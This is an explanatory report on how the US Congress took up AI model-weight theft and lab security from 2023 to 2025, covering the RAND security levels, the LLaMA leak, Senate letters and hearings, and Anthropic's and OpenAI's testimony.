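# US congressional attention to model theft and AI lab security, 2023 to 2025

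## What model theft is and how Congress can act on it

Model theft is the copying of an artificial intelligence model without permission from the company that built it. In the United States the concern centres on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. A small number of private companies build them, and most sell access over the internet without releasing the model itself. Between 2023 and 2025 members of Congress wrote letters about the risk, questioned witnesses, published outlines for legislation and introduced bills. They used the word "theft" for several quite different events, and their documents differ widely in how far they can compel anyone to act.

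### Weights and why a copy is enough

In practice, a model is a very large file of numbers called weights. During training, a developer runs text and other data through a network of simple calculations and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the output. Nearly everything the model can do depends on the final weights. Helen Toner, who heads a Georgetown University centre on security and technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, told senators that the file for a leading model probably runs to several terabytes, and that copying a file that large out of a company is difficult but possible (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*).

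Thieves have a motive to steal those numbers because they are expensive to produce. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a report from a policy research organisation, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens, which are words or parts of words. A thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture, which is the plan for how the numbers fit together, and computers powerful enough to run the model. RAND thought that a thief might work out the architecture from the weights.

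A thief who copies a model's weights can learn from them only some of the developer's unpublished knowledge about training, as Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*. The thief can run and alter the stolen model without having learned how to build the next one.

A developer cannot recall a stolen model, because the thief can copy the file at will. When a developer runs a model on its own servers, it can watch for abuse, block a customer or add a safeguard, but it can do none of this with a stolen copy. By 2024 RAND knew of one leading model, or arguably two, that had leaked and could not be recalled. It cited Meta's LLaMA, which leaked in March 2023, and a model from the French developer Mistral.

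The most sensitive models for national security may be unreleased ones. A 2025 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, argued that China could use stolen unreleased models to strengthen its military and speed up its own AI research, and so get around American limits on the sale of advanced chips.

### Five events under one word

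Suppose a company called Larch has spent $100 million training one model. The model's weights are stored in a two-terabyte file on a few servers. Customers type questions on a website and receive answers, but they never have access to the file.

An outsider may break in by finding a flaw in Larch's software or tricking an employee out of a password, then work through the network to the servers and copy the file. To guard against this, Larch can update its software promptly, require a second proof of identity at login and keep the weights on as few machines as possible. It can also limit how fast data leaves those machines. At a gigabyte a second, copying the file takes about 33 minutes. At a megabyte a second, still enough for more than 100,000 words of answers every second, it takes 23 days, so Larch has time to notice. The experts RAND consulted argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought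 them extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

The thief may also be someone who already works at Larch. Passwords and firewalls do little to stop an engineer with authorized access from copying the file. It helps more to let staff use the model only through software that doesn't give them access to the weights, and to require two people to approve any sensitive step. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, who had taken large volumes of confidential material while working at Google, much of it about the company's AI chips. Toner described this as the first conviction on AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act. Toner's other examples were an intrusion into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023 and a breach at the training-data supplier Mercor in 2026. Those two involved know-how and data, and none of the three cases was a theft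 of weights.

A leak begins with a copy that the developer shared willingly. If Larch sends the file to fifty university researchers and one of them posts it online, the weights have spread beyond Larch's control without a break-in, so better network security would not prevent this. The risk depends on whom Larch chose, on what terms, and whether those researchers needed the file or could have used the model through Larch's servers.

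Larch might also publish the file. RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, describes an open-weight release as one in which the developer deliberately makes the weights available for download, so that anyone can run, adjust or inspect the model. Protecting the weights from theft then serves no purpose, and the only safeguard is the earlier decision about whether to release them. RAND thought that decision should depend on whether the model's risks justify controlling access to it.

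In distillation, a rival trains its own model on the answers Larch's model gives, without taking the file. It opens thousands of accounts on Larch's website and asks millions of questions. The rival gains some of the model's abilities but, as Toner told the Senate, cannot take a whole model this way. In 2026 the developer Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies had carried out over 16 million such exchanges through more than 24,000 accounts. Larch can check who its customers are, cap the number of questions and look for suspicious patterns, but Toner warned that stricter controls would probably also catch legitimate users.

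Whether distillation counts as theft matters legally. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) argues that it generally does not, because a model's answers go to anyone with an account and are therefore hard to call trade secrets. Using false accounts to evade a ban may break computer crime law, though. RAND included distillation in its list of attacks on weights because it was studying mimicry as well as copying. In April 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously advanced a bill against distillation called the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank that wants the bill amended, considers existing law too weak to deal with state-affiliated extraction on an industrial scale. Sokhansanj's distinction is more useful for judging security proposals, because securing Larch's weights file would not prevent distillation,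 and checking customers' identities would not prevent someone from stealing the file.

### The RAND security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* gave Washington a scale for discussing protection against model theft. Toner cited that paper to the Senate. According to *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), the security policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft draw on *Securing AI Model Weights*, among other standards.

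RAND interviewed more than thirty experts from government, AI companies and the security industry, and listed 38 methods of attack in nine categories. The methods range from exploiting unpatched software and guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins, and attackers have already used the vast majority of them somewhere. The experts rated how feasible each method was for five grades of attacker, from amateurs to the strongest states. RAND generally assigned each safeguard to the lowest security level at which attackers could use the method it guards against. Eight methods were probably infeasible for the three weakest grades of attacker but feasible for one or both of the strongest two, so a company that plans only for criminals may never consider them.

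| Level | Attackers a system at this level can probably stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks by more experienced hackers | Two-step login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or opportunistic effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Restricted software for using the weights, an insider-threat programme |
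| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state cyber units | Isolated storage, limits on output built into hardware |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for stored weights, eight independent layers of security |

The scale covers insiders only from SL3 up, although RAND called them one of the biggest risks for a company at SL2. The definition of SL5 is also weaker than the table suggests, since it requires only that somebody could "plausibly" claim such protection. RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably take help from the national security agencies. No developer could therefore have complied at that time with a law requiring it to withstand the best efforts of a foreign state.

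RAND did not offer the levels as a complete standard or a set of rules to enforce. Its experts largely agreed about the first two levels but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some believed the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder the strongest states.

Estimates of developers' security levels come mostly from outsiders. Google DeepMind has said that it meets SL2. The blog post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* accepts that claim but considers SL2 inadequate for the models concerned. In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from mid-2026, puts them at roughly SL3, with a few SL4 measures in place at Anthropic. If that is right, they can probably hold off criminal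 gangs but not a well-resourced state. Even SL3 may be too high an estimate. The essay also describes how an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model in April 2026, though reaching a model is not the same as copying its weights.

### What each instrument of Congress can compel

Congress can respond to model theft in many ways, most of which don't change the law. The mildest is the oversight letter, in which members question a company or agency. Individual members can seek only voluntary cooperation, according to *Congressional Oversight and Investigations* (2024), a guide by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff. Only committees can issue a subpoena, which is an order to testify or hand over documents. Almost all House committees let the chair do so alone, while most Senate committees require the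 consent of the ranking member, the senior member of the minority party. A House committee chair can therefore usually follow up a letter with a subpoena, which two senators writing on their own cannot do.

A hearing puts witnesses' answers on the public record. Witnesses often come by invitation, but if someone defies a subpoena, Congress can seek a criminal prosecution for contempt or ask a federal court to declare that the person must comply. These powers only let a committee obtain information, so it can make an executive describe the company's security but cannot make the company improve it.

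A legislative framework is a published outline of what a law should contain, usually without statutory text. It shows which ideas have sponsors but binds no one. Reports by committees, task forces and working groups also mostly make recommendations. The reports that accompany defence bills can also direct an official to act by a set date. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) explains that such a direction is not legally binding, but agencies generally treat it as a mandate. It cannot compel a private developer to act. Congress also receives advice from commissions it has set up to study a subject, but neither Congress nor any company has to follow that advice.

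A bill is a proposed law and has no effect until it becomes law, which normally requires both chambers to pass identical text and the president to sign it. Committee approval, which often makes the news, comes early in that process. A bill expires if it has not become law by the end of the two-year Congress.

Congress could order developers to secure their weights, make security a condition of selling to the government, or direct an agency to write voluntary guidance. The defence law of December 2025 took the last and mildest of these approaches to theft by foreign states, directing the National Security Agency to write guidance.

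That law was the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets defence policy each year. Congress had enacted one for 64 consecutive fiscal years by fiscal 2025, so members often attach measures that belong to other committees and might stall on their own. Kraus (2026) found in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has been done through the NDAA. The 2025 act ran to 1,259 pages. It passed the House by 312 votes to 112 and the Senate by 77 to 20, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*, and few of those votes can have depended on its sections about AI security. Using a defence bill probably also affects which measures pass, since instructions to the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies fit such a bill more easily than general duties on private companies do.

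### The law in early 2023

At the start of 2023, no federal law specifically required AI developers to protect their model weights. General laws applied to the thief instead. Stealing a trade secret is a federal crime if it relates to a product in interstate or foreign commerce, or if the thief means to benefit a foreign power, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024). The owner could also sue under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covered breaking into computers. Trade secret law put some indirect pressure on developers, because information counts as a trade secret only if its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret. A careless developer risked losing its case against the thief but faced no penalty for poor security. Nuclear plants, electricity companies and health care providers, by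 contrast, already had to meet federal security standards. Mitch and colleagues concluded that government-enforced standards for AI developers would require new legislation.

The White House acted first. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to it to invest in cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards to protect unreleased model weights. The commitments carried no penalty of their own. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to tell the government who held the weights and how they were protected. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

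## The 2023 letter to Meta over the leaked LLaMA weights

Six weeks before the White House announced those commitments, two senators wrote to Meta, one of the seven companies, about the leaked weights of its LLaMA model, which had already spread beyond its control. RAND would cite the leak a year later. The senators asked detailed questions about how Meta had protected the weights. They treated Meta as careless rather than as the victim of a theft, and hinted that the spread may have served its interests.

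### How the weights got out

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in four sizes with roughly 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. OpenAI and Google had not released the weights of their newest models, but Meta let approved applicants download LLaMA's. According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry laboratories could apply through a link in the research paper, and Meta would decide case by case. The licence allowed research but not commercial use.

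Meta had kept the models small and trained them on an unusually large amount of text for their size, up to 1.4 trillion tokens, so that they could match much bigger models. According to the research paper *LLaMA* (2023), the 13-billion-weight version beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on most tests at about a tenth of the size, and could run on a single graphics chip. At two bytes per weight, a common format, even the largest version takes up about 130 gigabytes and fits on a laptop's drive. The small size made the models easier for researchers to study and for anyone to copy and run without permission.

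Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* reports that someone posted the models on 4chan, an anonymous message board, on 3 March, about a week after Meta began taking requests for access. The poster used BitTorrent, a system in which people who download a file also share it with others, so Meta had no central copy to take down. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called this the first public leak of a major technology firm's proprietary AI model.

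Meta did not deny the leak. It told Vice that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" and that it stood by its way of releasing models. The statement does not make clear whether an approved researcher passed the file on or someone got it by deceiving Meta. The company also seems to have tried to stop the file from spreading. GitHub, a site for sharing code, told one user that Meta had asked it to remove a copy for copyright infringement. Clément Delangue, who runs the model-sharing site Hugging Face, warned people against uploading the weights.

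### What the senators wrote

Three months later, on 6 June, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, and Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They were the chair and ranking member of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law (2023), which had heard from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the month before. They asked for answers by 15 June and did not mention a subpoena.

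Senators Blumenthal and Hawley began by acknowledging the benefits of open models. They argued that if many people can inspect a model, more of them will find its flaws and suggest fixes, and that researchers who have the whole model can run tests that are harder to do on closed systems such as GPT-4. They also worried that a few large companies could dominate AI, and thought open models could help prevent that.

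The senators' case against open release rested mainly on the developer's loss of control over the model, which also follows a theft. That point was sound, but their evidence of actual harm was much weaker. People had used Stable Diffusion, an openly released image generator, to make sexual images of real people, but the senators also reported that criminals had misused ChatGPT, a closed system. For LLaMA itself, they pointed to automated conversations on the dating app Tinder and to Alpaca, a Stanford chatbot built on LLaMA that its makers took down after it gave false and troubling answers. They found it "easy to imagine" spammers adopting the model, which suggests they did not know of any who had. They also wrote that 96% of deepfakes feature women, but in the headline of the article they cited, 96% is the share of deepfake videos that are pornographic.

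The senators also compared how the models responded to a criminal request, for a note from someone posing as a son who needed money. ChatGPT refused, and LLaMA wrote the note. The comparison wasn't quite fair, because ChatGPT was a finished product that OpenAI had trained to refuse such requests, while LLaMA was a raw model that Meta had trained to predict the next word. Meta could have added similar training before release, but anyone with a model's weights can remove that training by training the model further.

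The senators' most serious charge was that Meta "appears to have failed to conduct any meaningful risk assessment" before the release. They inferred this from Meta's published documents, which contained little about testing or preventing abuse apart from measurements of bias, and much less than OpenAI had published about GPT-4. Meta may still have made an assessment internally. In its announcement, Meta presented the research-only licence as a way to prevent misuse, but it did not discuss what would happen if a recipient passed the weights on, which was the most important risk in this case.

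### The nine questions

The senators mixed questions about security with others that had little to do with it.

| Subject | Questions | What the senators wanted to know |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the weights | 1, 2, 4, 5 | Who received them, what safeguards applied, what Meta did after the spread, and whether it had considered safer ways to give access |
| Abuse of the model | 3 | What Meta had done to stop LLaMA from helping with fraud, self-harm and cybercrime |
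| Decisions to release | 6, 7 | When Meta would keep a model private, and how it weighed the risks |
| User data | 8, 9 | Whether Meta trained LLaMA on Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp data, and when it used personal data for AI research |

Question 1 most resembled a security review. The senators asked what assessment Meta had made of the chance that LLaMA would reach people it hadn't approved. They also asked how many researchers had received the weights, how Meta had vetted those researchers, which technical and administrative safeguards it had used or considered, and whom it had consulted. Meta later said that it had received more than 100,000 requests for access, but not how many it had approved. It's hard to see how Meta could have vetted people closely with anything like that volume.

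In question 2 the senators asked how Meta had tracked the spread and misuse of the model since the leak, including on its own platforms, and requested copies of any takedown notices. In question 4 they asked what Meta had changed as a result.

Question 5 was probably the most useful for policy. The senators asked whether Meta had considered giving researchers access through an API, which lets outside software send requests to a model on the developer's servers, or through a sandbox, a restricted environment that Meta would run. Either would have prevented this kind of leak by letting researchers study LLaMA's behaviour without a copy of the weights. But researchers would have lost some of the freedom to examine and alter the model, which the senators had praised earlier in the letter. The senators seem to have recognised this trade-off, because they also asked when Meta thought full access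 was necessary despite the risk.

### Leak, theft or release

Blumenthal and Hawley put "leak" in quotation marks in the first sentence of their letter, as did the headline of Sen. Josh Hawley's press release, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023). They wrote that Meta "should have known that LLaMA would be broadly disseminated". They pointed out that Meta called the event a leak while its chief AI scientist had described open models as key to its commercial success. A reader could easily take the letter as accusing Meta of wanting the weights to spread, though the senators did not make that accusation.

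Meta filed takedown requests, which it would have had little reason to do if it had welcomed the spread of the weights. But its plans for its next model suggest that it did not much mind losing control of LLaMA. It seems most likely that Meta was careless with a file it did not consider very sensitive.

The senators did not mention theft, espionage or China in the letter. They feared that spammers, fraudsters and other criminals could now download the model like anyone else, and their main complaint was about Meta's decision to give the file to outsiders. The letter is therefore a poor example of congressional concern about weight theft, even though an unauthorised copy prompted it.

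### The objection from open-source developers

Several AI researchers and executives told VentureBeat, a technology news site, that the letter threatened open-source AI. Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute think tank, called it a "nasty gram". He acknowledged that the senators had not said they would regulate open models, but he thought the letter carried an implied "or else". He predicted that lawmakers would restrict open source without passing a law, by pressuring the companies that host open models or do business with their developers.

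Thierer had a point about the implied threat. The senators introduced their questions by saying that Congress was considering legislation and oversight, and a company that gets such a letter from a subcommittee's chair and ranking member will naturally wonder whether Congress will act. But he left out the senators' praise for open source, and Meta did not back down, though smaller developers with fewer lawyers might have.

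Others objected to the letter's substance. Christopher Manning, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory, thought the risk of the release was acceptable because LLaMA was smaller and less capable than the largest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. His argument about size was weak, since Meta had designed LLaMA to beat larger models. He was more persuasive when he noted that a research institute backed by the United Arab Emirates had just released an even better model, which the US government could hardly have stopped. That model came out after LLaMA leaked, so it doesn't justify Meta's decision in February, but it suggests that tighter control at Meta would only have delayed the spread of such models.

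Vipul Ved Prakash, whose company Together was building an open copy of LLaMA's training data, doubted the spam threat. He had helped build a widely used spam filter and said spammers had much cheaper ways to write messages. William Falcon, who ran the AI company Lightning AI, said it almost felt as if OpenAI and Congress were working together. He offered no evidence, though the senators had cited OpenAI's refusals and documentation as the better example. These critics mostly worked on open models or favoured lighter regulation, so they do not represent the whole field.

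VentureBeat reported that two weeks after the letter, Delangue told a House committee that the United States might not lead the world in AI without open-source software.

### Meta's response

Meta does not appear to have published an answer to the nine questions, though it may have replied in private. Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat, and in the same week he told Meta's staff that the company remained committed to an open approach to AI research. A week after the letter, VentureBeat relayed a report that Meta was preparing a commercial version of its next model.

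Meta released that model, Llama 2, on 18 July, less than five weeks after the senators' deadline. Meta (2023) made the weights available free for both research and commercial use. It argued that openness was safer, because thousands of outside developers could test the models and find problems quickly.

Llama 2 was a real improvement on the abuse risks that concerned the senators. Meta had its own staff and outside testers try to provoke harmful answers from the chat versions, and used the results in further training. It also published a guide for developers, an account of the model's known problems and a policy that banned certain uses. These steps partly addressed the complaints about refusals and documentation, although Meta had probably begun much of the work before June. But Meta loosened its control of the weights. It dropped the case-by-case approval of researchers that had failed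 in March, which made the questions about vetting and sandboxes largely irrelevant to the new model.

Three days after that release, Meta joined the White House commitments to protect unreleased model weights. The promise covered only weights that a company had not chosen to publish, so it was consistent with the release.

### The exchange of 25 July

Blumenthal returned to the letter a week after Llama 2 came out, in the last minutes of a subcommittee hearing that had also covered model theft. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), Blumenthal said that Meta had released the first version without much thought about risk and that it "was leaked, or it was somehow made known". He acknowledged that the second version had more safety documentation, but suspected that business interests were driving Meta's decisions. He did not say whether Meta had answered him.

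All three witnesses worried about open release, for different reasons. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI at the University of Montreal, said that he had supported open source throughout his career and that only a tiny minority of open code was dangerous. He argued that publishing that code gives bad actors a tool they can use with little expertise or computing power. He wanted the government to define which systems are dangerous, update the definition as AI improves, and ensure that developers evaluate such systems carefully before releasing them. He also wanted universities to set up ethics boards for AI research like those in medicine.

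Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was the least critical of the three about models already in circulation. He thought their risks were relatively limited and wasn't sure he objected to them. He feared that the models of two or three years later could help people make biological weapons. Like the senators, he stressed that developers lose control of a model after releasing it openly. He also thought "open source" was a misleading name for large companies publishing models that cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train. Amodei had a commercial interest in the question because Anthropic competed with Meta and sold access to closed models, but his distinction between current and future models went somewhat against that interest.

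Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thought that open-source developers should consider whether they ought to be liable for harm done with their models. He said that if a company sold enriched uranium in supermarkets and a customer built a bomb, the company would bear some responsibility, whatever warning it had printed on the packet. He also wanted investigators to be able to trace a harmful output back to the model that produced it.

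Bengio's and Russell's proposals would have imposed duties on developers that publish models, but would not have required companies that keep their weights private to protect them better.

### From spam to China

On 19 September, Meta defended itself before a different committee, the Senate Intelligence Committee, chaired by Virginia Democrat Mark Warner. In the official record, *Advancing Intelligence in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Warner warns that publicly releasing weights helps foreign governments as well as startups and university researchers, and that those governments will use American models for military and intelligence purposes. Blumenthal and Hawley had not mentioned this danger.

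Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, answered that open models become shared infrastructure, as open-source software did for the internet, and that information spreads especially fast among American companies. In his written statement, *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (2023), he claimed that the United States could improve open models faster than its adversaries could obtain and build on them. He also conceded that not every model can or should be open.

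Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies Chinese AI, agreed with LeCun about basic internet protocols but was less convinced about powerful models. He noted that OpenAI offered ChatGPT through an API and could therefore refuse to serve developers in China. Ding's answer addressed Warner's question better, because even if LeCun was right about which country benefits more, a foreign military could still gain a good deal from a free model. The committee sent Meta further questions, and its record lists a written response from the company dated 12 January 2024.

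An example of what Warner feared appeared later in 2024. Six Chinese researchers, some from the army's Academy of Military Sciences, had adapted a 13-billion-weight Llama model into a military chatbot called ChatBIT, according to The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions*. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but Meta had no practical way to enforce them on anyone who already had the weights. Both the leaked LLaMA and Llama 2 came in a 13-billion-weight version, so that description doesn't show whether the researchers started from leaked weights or published ones.

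John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on competition with China, responded with a statement calling for a "critical reassessment" of how the country protects its technological edge, but he put no questions to Meta (House China Select Committee, *Moolenaar*, 2024). A Meta spokesperson called the role of "a single and outdated version" of an American open model irrelevant, given how much China was spending on AI (quoted in Slashdot, *Facebook Whistleblower Alleges Meta's AI Model Llama Was Used to Help DeepSeek*).

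Blumenthal and Hawley wrote to Zuckerberg again on 1 April 2025, this time with Ron Johnson, the Wisconsin Republican who chaired the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2025). They were investigating claims that Meta had built censorship tools for the Chinese Communist Party to enter the Chinese market. One of their seven requests concerned AI and covered all records on the use of Llama or other Meta models by the Chinese military, the Chinese developer DeepSeek or any arm of the party. They gave Meta until 21 April. In 2023 the two senators had asked Meta to explain itself, whereas they were now asking for existing records, which is harder to satisfy with general assurances, though the letter was not a subpoena.

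The claims came from Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, who testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 9 April. In her written statement, Wynn-Williams (2025) said that Llama had "contributed significantly" to Chinese advances such as DeepSeek. This deserves some caution because the company dismissed her in 2017 (Fortune, 2025), more than five years before LLaMA existed, so she could not have seen any of this from inside Meta. Meta called her testimony "divorced from reality and riddled with false claims".

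The next day Hawley invited Zuckerberg to testify under oath. His letter listed allegations including that China had used Meta's AI for military purposes (Sen. Josh Hawley, *‘We Look Forward to Hearing the Truth’*, 2025). He wrote to Zuckerberg again in July 2026, this time about Meta's legal campaign against Wynn-Williams (McKinnon, *Hawley Investigates Meta’s Treatment of Whistleblower Who Alleged China Ties*, 2026). None of these letters limited what Meta could publish. In August 2026 the company said it would openly release Muse Spark 1.2, one of its most powerful models (International Business Times, *Meta Shares Rise After Open Sourcing a Powerful AI*, 2026).

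## Testimony on weight theft in the 2023 Senate hearings

At the July 2023 hearing where Blumenthal brought up his letter to Meta, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei asked Congress to require AI companies, including his own, to protect their models from theft. The hearing lasted two and a quarter hours, but model theft took up only a few sentences. The senators were much more interested in biological weapons, faked election videos and the supply of computer chips.

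### Matheny and Altman

Jason Matheny, the chief executive of RAND, testified to the Senate on 8 March, five days after someone posted LLaMA online. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.*, Amodei (2023) cited Matheny as having concerns about AI and biology similar to his own, but the citation doesn't show that Matheny had warned senators about theft. RAND's study of model weights came out the following year.

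Sam Altman of OpenAI testified before Blumenthal's subcommittee on 16 May and answered further questions in writing five weeks later. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked what Congress should consider when regulating AI, and Dick Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the full committee, asked which safeguards Altman supported. Altman gave both senators the same answer in *Questions for the Record* (2023), saying that OpenAI supported registration and licensing for future models likely to be more capable than those already shown to be safe. He wrote that the government could require licence holders to assess risks before release and "adopt state-of-the-art security and deployment safeguards".

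Altman didn't say what this security should protect, or against whom. Weights would be an obvious candidate, but the only thing he specifically wanted to keep secure was the information that companies would disclose to the government. The licences he proposed were for future models, so OpenAI apparently wouldn't have had to meet the security requirement for GPT-4. A company could also meet a "state of the art" standard by keeping up with its competitors, even if none of them could keep out a foreign intelligence service.

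### Amodei's argument

Amodei's written testimony for 25 July runs to six pages and mentions theft twice. He did not set out the case for a security rule in one place, but its steps are clear enough:

1. AI models are improving quickly and predictably.
2. Within two or three years, they may be able to guide people without specialist training through the hardest parts of a biological attack.
3. Careful developers can put safeguards on the models they run, but dangerous people may get a model some other way, including by stealing one.
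4. Trained models therefore belong to a supply chain, along with chips and the equipment for making chips, and the United States must secure all of it.
5. Companies that build frontier models should have to meet strict cybersecurity standards for storing them.

To support the claim about speed, Amodei estimated that developers used two to five times as many chips to train a model each year, that their algorithms became about twice as efficient each year, and that chip speed doubled every one to two years. He said that multiplying the number of chips, their speed and the efficiency of the algorithms gives a rough measure of a system's power. On his figures, that measure grows by a factor of about 6 to 20 a year, or 32 to 400 over two years. It measures what goes into a model and doesn't show what the model could do for someone in a laboratory.

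Amodei based his warning about biological attacks on a six-month study that Anthropic had conducted with biosecurity experts. It tested whether models could supply knowledge that such an attack requires and that people can't find on Google or in textbooks. The models of 2023 supplied some of it, incompletely and unreliably. Amodei thought "a straightforward extrapolation" pointed to a substantial risk that models would supply all the missing pieces in two to three years. He described the findings only in broad terms and offered senators a private briefing. Withholding the details was sensible because they might help an attacker, but it meant that nobody could check the extrapolation from the public record.

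No witness or senator challenged this forecast at the hearing. Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, supported it with an exercise in which chatbots gave MIT students the names of four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour, along with advice on obtaining them. Russell did not report how the students would have done with an ordinary search engine. Much of the later disagreement among researchers has been over how much a chatbot adds to what a determined amateur could find and do without one.

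Amodei said in a single sentence that dangerous people might get a capable model by building it from scratch, stealing it from a company's servers, or adapting an open model if open models became powerful enough. He gave no example of a stolen model and did not estimate how likely theft was.

Amodei feared that AI would let people without specialist skills carry out biological attacks, but those people are among the least likely to be able to break into Anthropic. A foreign intelligence service might manage the break-in, but it could probably hire biologists anyway. His argument about theft is strongest if a skilled thief sells the weights to less skilled people or posts them online. Amodei did not describe that route, though the spread of LLaMA had shown how quickly a single copy can multiply.

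Theft by a foreign state fits better with what Amodei wrote about America's lead in AI. He wanted new models to pass rigorous safety tests before release, and he accepted that this might slow AI development substantially. If rivals copied American models during that slowdown, the United States would lose its lead. He told senators that if the country secured its equipment, chips and models, it would have enough "breathing room" to regulate its own companies strictly.

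The most disputed part of the argument was his description of trained models as "vulnerable to 'export' through cybertheft or uncontrolled release". Open release had many defenders, including Meta and the developers who objected to the LLaMA letter, and they did not accept that publishing a model belonged in the same category as having one stolen. That dispute has continued, and it affects how much a security rule can achieve, because a thief gains much less by stealing a model from Anthropic's servers if anyone can download one nearly as capable.

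Amodei concluded that frontier developers "should have to comply with stringent cybersecurity standards in how they store" their systems. This was firmer than Altman's suggestion about licence holders, but it left Congress to decide which agency would write the standards, how it would punish a company that ignored them, and how strong an attacker they should keep out. Amodei wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, to oversee safety testing, but he did not propose it for security. The word "store" is also narrow, because a developer has to load the weights onto many machines to answer customers, and a thief may find those copies easier to reach than the one in storage.

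Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had shared its views on good cybersecurity practice with the government and other developers, and was "moving to implement these practices". This is good evidence of what Anthropic told Congress, and the wording suggests that the work was unfinished, but it is poor evidence of how well Anthropic protected its weights. Although the witnesses took an oath, it would be hard to prove such a vague statement false. No senator asked who could access the weights of Claude 2, which Anthropic had launched that month, or whether anyone had tried to steal them. The testimony also does not show that Anthropic or its competitors were insecure. To find out, the senators would have needed something like test results from outside experts, and they did not ask for any.

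### Hawley's questions about chips

In his spoken opening statement, Amodei shortened the recommendation. According to the transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he described a supply chain running from chipmaking equipment to chips "and even the security of AI models" on companies' servers. He left out the mandatory standards, which he had proposed on the fifth page of his written testimony.

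Hawley began his second round of questions with Amodei's first recommendation, securing the supply chain. He asked where most AI chips were made. Amodei started to describe the whole chain, which ended with finished models that sit on a server and "in theory, could be stolen or released in an uncontrolled way". Hawley said he understood, and asked about the chips again. Amodei said they were made in several places but that TSMC, a manufacturer in Taiwan, was an important part of production.

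Hawley then asked whether the United States should restrict or ban components from China. Amodei said he didn't know much about that, and suggested thinking "in the other direction", about whether the products of America's own supply chain were ending up in the wrong places. He said Anthropic had published a blog post that day about this problem as it applied to models. He added that a company might spend many millions of dollars, and perhaps one day billions, training a model, and would not want "some state actor or criminal or rogue organization" to steal it and use it irresponsibly.

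This was the longest statement about model theft at the hearing. Hawley said he would approach the problem "from a slightly different angle" and asked what would happen to AI production if China successfully invaded Taiwan. Amodei said a very large fraction of the chips passed through Taiwan at some stage. Russell said that an invasion the next day would leave the country "in a huge amount of trouble", and that as far as he knew there were plans to sabotage TSMC's factories in that event. Amodei added that moving production to the United States might take five to seven years, but that he expected the dangers he had described in two or three. Hawley called for separating American supply chains from China's, then turned to the low wages of Kenyan workers who had screened violent text for OpenAI.

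Hawley used "supply chain" to describe the risk that China could cut off goods the United States needed, while Amodei used it to describe the risk that a valuable American product could get out. Journalists also interpreted the phrase differently. Fox News reported that Amodei wanted limits on exporting equipment for developing AI. BNN Bloomberg (2023) came closer to what he had said, describing a chain that ran from semiconductors to the models.

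Hawley may also have had little sympathy for a company afraid of losing an expensive asset. He had spent his first round of questions asking Amodei about Google's investment in Anthropic, which press reports put at $300 million for at least a tenth of the company. In his view, the real nightmare was one, two or three corporations controlling AI. A law to protect those corporations' models from theft would not have eased that worry, and might have looked like a favour to them.

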